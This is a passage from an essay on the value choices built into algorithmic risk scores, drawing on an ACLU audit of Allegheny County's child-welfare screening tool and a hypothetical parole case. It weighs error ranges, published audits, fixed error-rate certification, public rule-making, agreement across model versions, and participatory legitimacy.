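The simplest proposal is to drop words like "high" and report a probability with an error range. This applies Jeffrey's reply to Rudner and leaves the parole board to decide how much risk to accept. It works only if the board and the firm interpret the number the same way and the range covers everything important that the firm is unsure about.

Labels on risk scores can hide the probabilities behind them, as a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows. When someone reports suspected neglect to the county's hotline, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores each child from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. The score ranks the estimated chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. A 20 puts a child in the top 5 percent of earlier cases, but courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score,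 according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union. Printing the probability would correct the impression that a child who scores 20 is almost certain to be removed.

The county has moved in the other direction. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that when a household scores 18 or more and includes a child under 16, staff see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. The software then selects an investigation by default, though supervisors regularly override that choice. The department has also suggested showing separate scores for several outcomes, which would show more clearly that "risk" has more than one meaning.

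Error ranges usually cover only chance variation in the data. Suppose the firm reports that Ross has a 45 to 55 percent chance of a new arrest. That range doesn't account for the difference between arrests and offences, which could be much larger than 5 points. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether an action would be justified at every point in the range. By that test, the board could keep Ross in prison if the threshold were 40 percent, because the whole range is above it, but not if it were 50 percent. This is a sensible rule for punishments, but it gives the prisoner the benefit of the doubt. With the 50 percent threshold, a board that demanded the same certainty before releasing anyone would keep Ross in prison on the same evidence.

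### An audit that lists the choices

Another proposal is for developers to publish every value choice and the reason for it. Johnson supports building such explicit choices into algorithms. She gives the example of a method for equalizing recidivism predictions across racial groups. Its developers openly leave it to policymakers and ethicists to judge whether equal predictions are the right goal.

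The Allegheny audit is a good model for such a list, although outsiders had to compile it. The auditors obtained the county's records and the tool's weights, then changed one design choice at a time to see who was affected. They found three values in the design.

| Design choice | Value judgment | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One label per household, based partly on the highest-scoring child | A family is as risky as its riskiest child | 33% of Black households and 20% of others would be "high risk" |
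| Use of juvenile probation and mental health records | More data is better, even from agencies that treat groups unequally | 27% of cases with Black households and 9% of others had a probation record |
| Features that record whether someone was ever in a public system | Old contact with the authorities should always count | 65% of cases with Black households and 40% of others had a county jail record |

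The first choice, easily overlooked, is how to combine the scores of children in the same family. The auditors imagine a call about the youngest of three children, who are aged 5, 10 and 15 and have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The county could show staff all three scores, or only the 5. Under its actual policy, it labels the whole family "high risk". When the auditors scored children separately, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at most scores, so much of the gap appeared only when the county combined the scores. Differences in the number of children did not explain this.

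The auditors also rebuilt the model without the probation records, and its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Leaving out the "ever in" features had the same small effect. This weakens an argument the county had made for the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) agreed with the county's ethics reviewers that failing to use the most accurate tool available would itself be ethically questionable. Even under that principle, a difference of 0.002 gives little reason to choose one version over the other. However, two models with nearly equal AUCs could still differ noticeably among the highest-scoring children, because AUC summarizes the whole ranking. The auditors also worked mainly with a version that the county had replaced by the time they published, though they believed that several of the same choices remained.

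The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. In a statement carried by Fortune (2023), the county said it was "not aware of any concerns" about its disability-related data from earlier evaluations or community feedback. It declined to answer the Associated Press's questions about the ACLU's criticisms (*Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*), but defended the data as predictive and argued that parents with disabilities may need extra support. In its 2024 review of the research, the county did not address the audit directly. It argued that the tool had reduced racial disparities and that many objections from parents, lawyers and social workers did not appear justified.

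Good evidence supports the claim about disparities. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, staff investigated reports about Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three authors helped build the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

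These results are compatible with the audit because Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the tool with staff working without it, while the auditors compare it with other possible designs. The county's tool can be fairer than its staff used to be and still less fair than a version that scored each child separately.

### What disclosure leaves out

The auditors needed a large data set and the skill to retrain a model, and few families have either. The Associated Press found a 241-page technical report on the county's website, but Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a couple with disabilities whose baby the county had placed in foster care, could not find out what score the tool had given them, if any. The county's own review describes research in which even hotline workers did not know what data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different entries to find out.

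Publishing a choice doesn't justify it. In a footnote to their 2017 report, the developers described one cutoff for selecting features as "rather arbitrary". That was honest, but it gave families no reason to accept the result.

A short public summary can also omit a choice that is explained in the technical documents. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's 2024 review explains that the developers trained the model to predict court-ordered removal. Someone who read only the web page would not learn that the county had chosen removal as a stand-in for harm.

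Disclosure can also obscure who had power. Pandey and Saxena (2026) analysed 22 documents about public-sector AI in Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. One Allegheny document calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project, but doesn't record what anyone said at them. The outside participants included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records feed the tool do not appear as participants in any of the documents. If the county justified a design choice by saying "we consulted the community", the statement could be true and still mislead readers about whom it consulted.

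### Error rates fixed in advance

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for which a public authority, rather than the developer, would set the highest acceptable probability of failure. The authority also specifies the conditions the system must cope with. Engineers then make many small changes to inputs that the system has classified correctly, estimate how often a change leads to a wrong answer, and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the result is within the authority's limit. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where critical functions such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

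This would put the decision about inductive risk where defenders of neutral measurement say it belongs. Fixing the limit first would also stop officials from choosing whatever limit the finished product happens to meet. The test doesn't require access to the system's inner workings, so a company couldn't use trade secrecy to avoid it.

Levy and Perl use the example of a car's emergency brake, where everyone agrees that overlooking a pedestrian is a failure. In Ross's case, someone would first have to decide whether a "low" score was a failure if police later arrested him without charge. The test also measures stability rather than accuracy. Ross's instrument doesn't use his address, so it would give the same score if a clerk misspelled his street, but it could still be bad at predicting crime. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate does not cover fairness or explanation. The certificate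 also depends on a legitimate process for setting the limit, which they leave to governments to design.

An authority could adapt the idea to ordinary errors, but it would need separate limits for false positives and false negatives, since a detector that never flags anything can still have a low overall error rate. The authority might also want equal error rates for every group and scores that mean the same for each, but Chouldechova's theorem shows that an imperfect detector cannot meet both requirements when base rates differ between groups.

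Checking the limits could require many samples. Under the statistical bound that Levy and Perl use, a university would need about 23,000 essays known to be written by people to be 99 percent confident that a detector's true false positive rate was no more than one percentage point above the measured rate. By the same formula, certifying the brake at one failure in a billion would take over two billion billion images. They admit that the bound is conservative, and other methods need fewer samples.

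### Design choices as rule-making

Government agencies often buy their algorithms from outside developers. In "Procurement as Policy" (2019), the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that agencies that treat this as ordinary purchasing leave policy decisions to the seller. As the ACLU summarizes their argument, those decisions can then violate the legal ban on "arbitrary and capricious" agency action. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to follow the procedures they use for other policies, with expert deliberation, a factual record and public participation.

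In Ross's state, the corrections department would have to publish its plan to count arrests, invite comments and explain its final choice, instead of presenting the definition as a technical detail. Defence lawyers could argue for counting convictions instead before the firm built anything, and a court could later review the department's reasons.

Comments sometimes change a tool. The Justice Department dropped age at first arrest from PATTERN after receiving them, although it continued to count arrests. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies mostly record objections that fit their own categories, such as worries about data security, and filter out the objection that a tool should not exist. In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition testified at public hearings, but the city council renewed the contract. A 2021 law requires a hearing and a vote before the police adopt new surveillance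 technology, except in emergencies, which the police define.

Oakland's law is stronger because the city council can approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But plaintiffs in a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

Pandey and Saxena show that a record of consultation is weak evidence of influence. But people can lose an argument even when officials have listened to them, and no one can tell from documents alone what the officials considered. An elected council that hears objections and votes against them has at least taken responsibility for the choice.

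Rule-making is also slow, while developers often revise their tools. Allegheny County had used several versions of its tool by 2023 and had repeatedly changed the policies attached to the scores. The county could hardly hold a full consultation about every update. If it exempted technical updates, someone would have to decide which ones were technical, and people would disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about neutrality.

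### Acting only where several versions agree

The Allegheny models with and without the disputed records were almost equally accurate, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. Developers could therefore build several defensible versions of an instrument, with the legal consequence applying only where the versions agree. Nobody would then lose their freedom because a developer preferred one reasonable definition to another.

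Suppose a state builds three versions of Ross's instrument, one to predict arrests, one convictions and one returns to prison. They flag 100, 110 and 120 of 1,000 prisoners respectively, but only 70 people are on all three lists. Another 40 are on two lists and 40 are on just one. Suppose 90 of the 1,000 would commit a new offence if released: 49 of the 70 on all three lists, 16 of the 40 on two, 8 of the 40 on one, and 17 of the 850 whom no version flags.

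| The state holds people flagged by | People held | Held needlessly | Released and reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 70 | 21 | 41 |
| At least two | 110 | 45 | 25 |
| At least one | 150 | 77 | 17 |

Requiring all three versions to agree, rather than two, prevents 24 needless detentions but releases 16 more people who reoffend. The rule therefore favours false negatives over false positives. People on exactly two lists have a 40 percent chance of reoffending, and officials still have to compare the harms to decide whether to hold them. If the state considers a wrongful release twice as bad as a needless detention, its threshold is 33 percent and it should hold them. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and it should release them.

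The wording of the law also matters. A law that holds only people whom every version calls dangerous would hold 70 people, while a law that releases only people whom every version calls safe would hold 150. Both laws require agreement, but the first would release the 80 people on whom the versions disagree, and the second would hold them.

Someone also has to choose the versions. Adding a fourth can shorten the list of 70 but never lengthen it, so a developer who included an eccentric model could free people who would be held under the other three. Mukundan and colleagues also warn that several measures can agree because they share the same institutional bias. All three versions here depend on whom the police catch, so they could all overstate the risk for people from a heavily patrolled district.

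Comparing versions is still useful, even if the state doesn't require agreement, because it can show a prisoner's lawyer which design choice to challenge.

### Legitimacy instead of neutrality

Some critics think neutrality is the wrong aim. Johnson argues that nobody can have a duty to build value-free algorithms if such algorithms are impossible. She recommends ethical review boards like those that oversee scientific research. Pandey and Saxena want the people affected to hold power that the agency cannot take away. They point to early Scandinavian projects in which workers helped design workplace technology and trade unions could enforce the agreements. Mukundan and colleagues emphasize contestability, meaning that a person should be able to challenge how an institution has characterized them without proving some unknowable truth about themselves. On that view, Ross should be able to dispute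 his score without proving that he will never commit another burglary.

This approach has a clear advantage over the proposals above because it doesn't require anyone to find a point in the design process after which no value choices are made. People can accept a contested definition if they had a fair chance to influence it and can appeal against its results. Many laws depend on value judgments and are legitimate for much the same reasons.

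But courts also have to decide facts about individuals, which a fair vote can't settle. Suppose Allegheny County consulted affected parents at length and gave them real power, and everyone agreed to count jail records. If a clerk then entered a stranger's record in a mother's file, her score would still be wrong. She would need evidence that a judge could accept whichever side presented it. Conditional neutrality provides some of this, since her expert and the county's could each recalculate the score and should get the same number. Without such a standard, the hearing could depend on which side had the more persuasive expert, as may sometimes happen when evaluators choose between Static-99R's norm groups.

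Evidence can be impartial in this sense and still reflect values. Judges routinely apply definitions that legislatures chose for political reasons, and they can do so impartially if they apply them the same way to everyone. But both the court and the person the score describes need access to the definitions, the data and the arithmetic. The Hackneys had no such access, so even if parents with disabilities had helped decide which records the tool should count, the couple could not have checked whether the county had applied that decision correctly to them.
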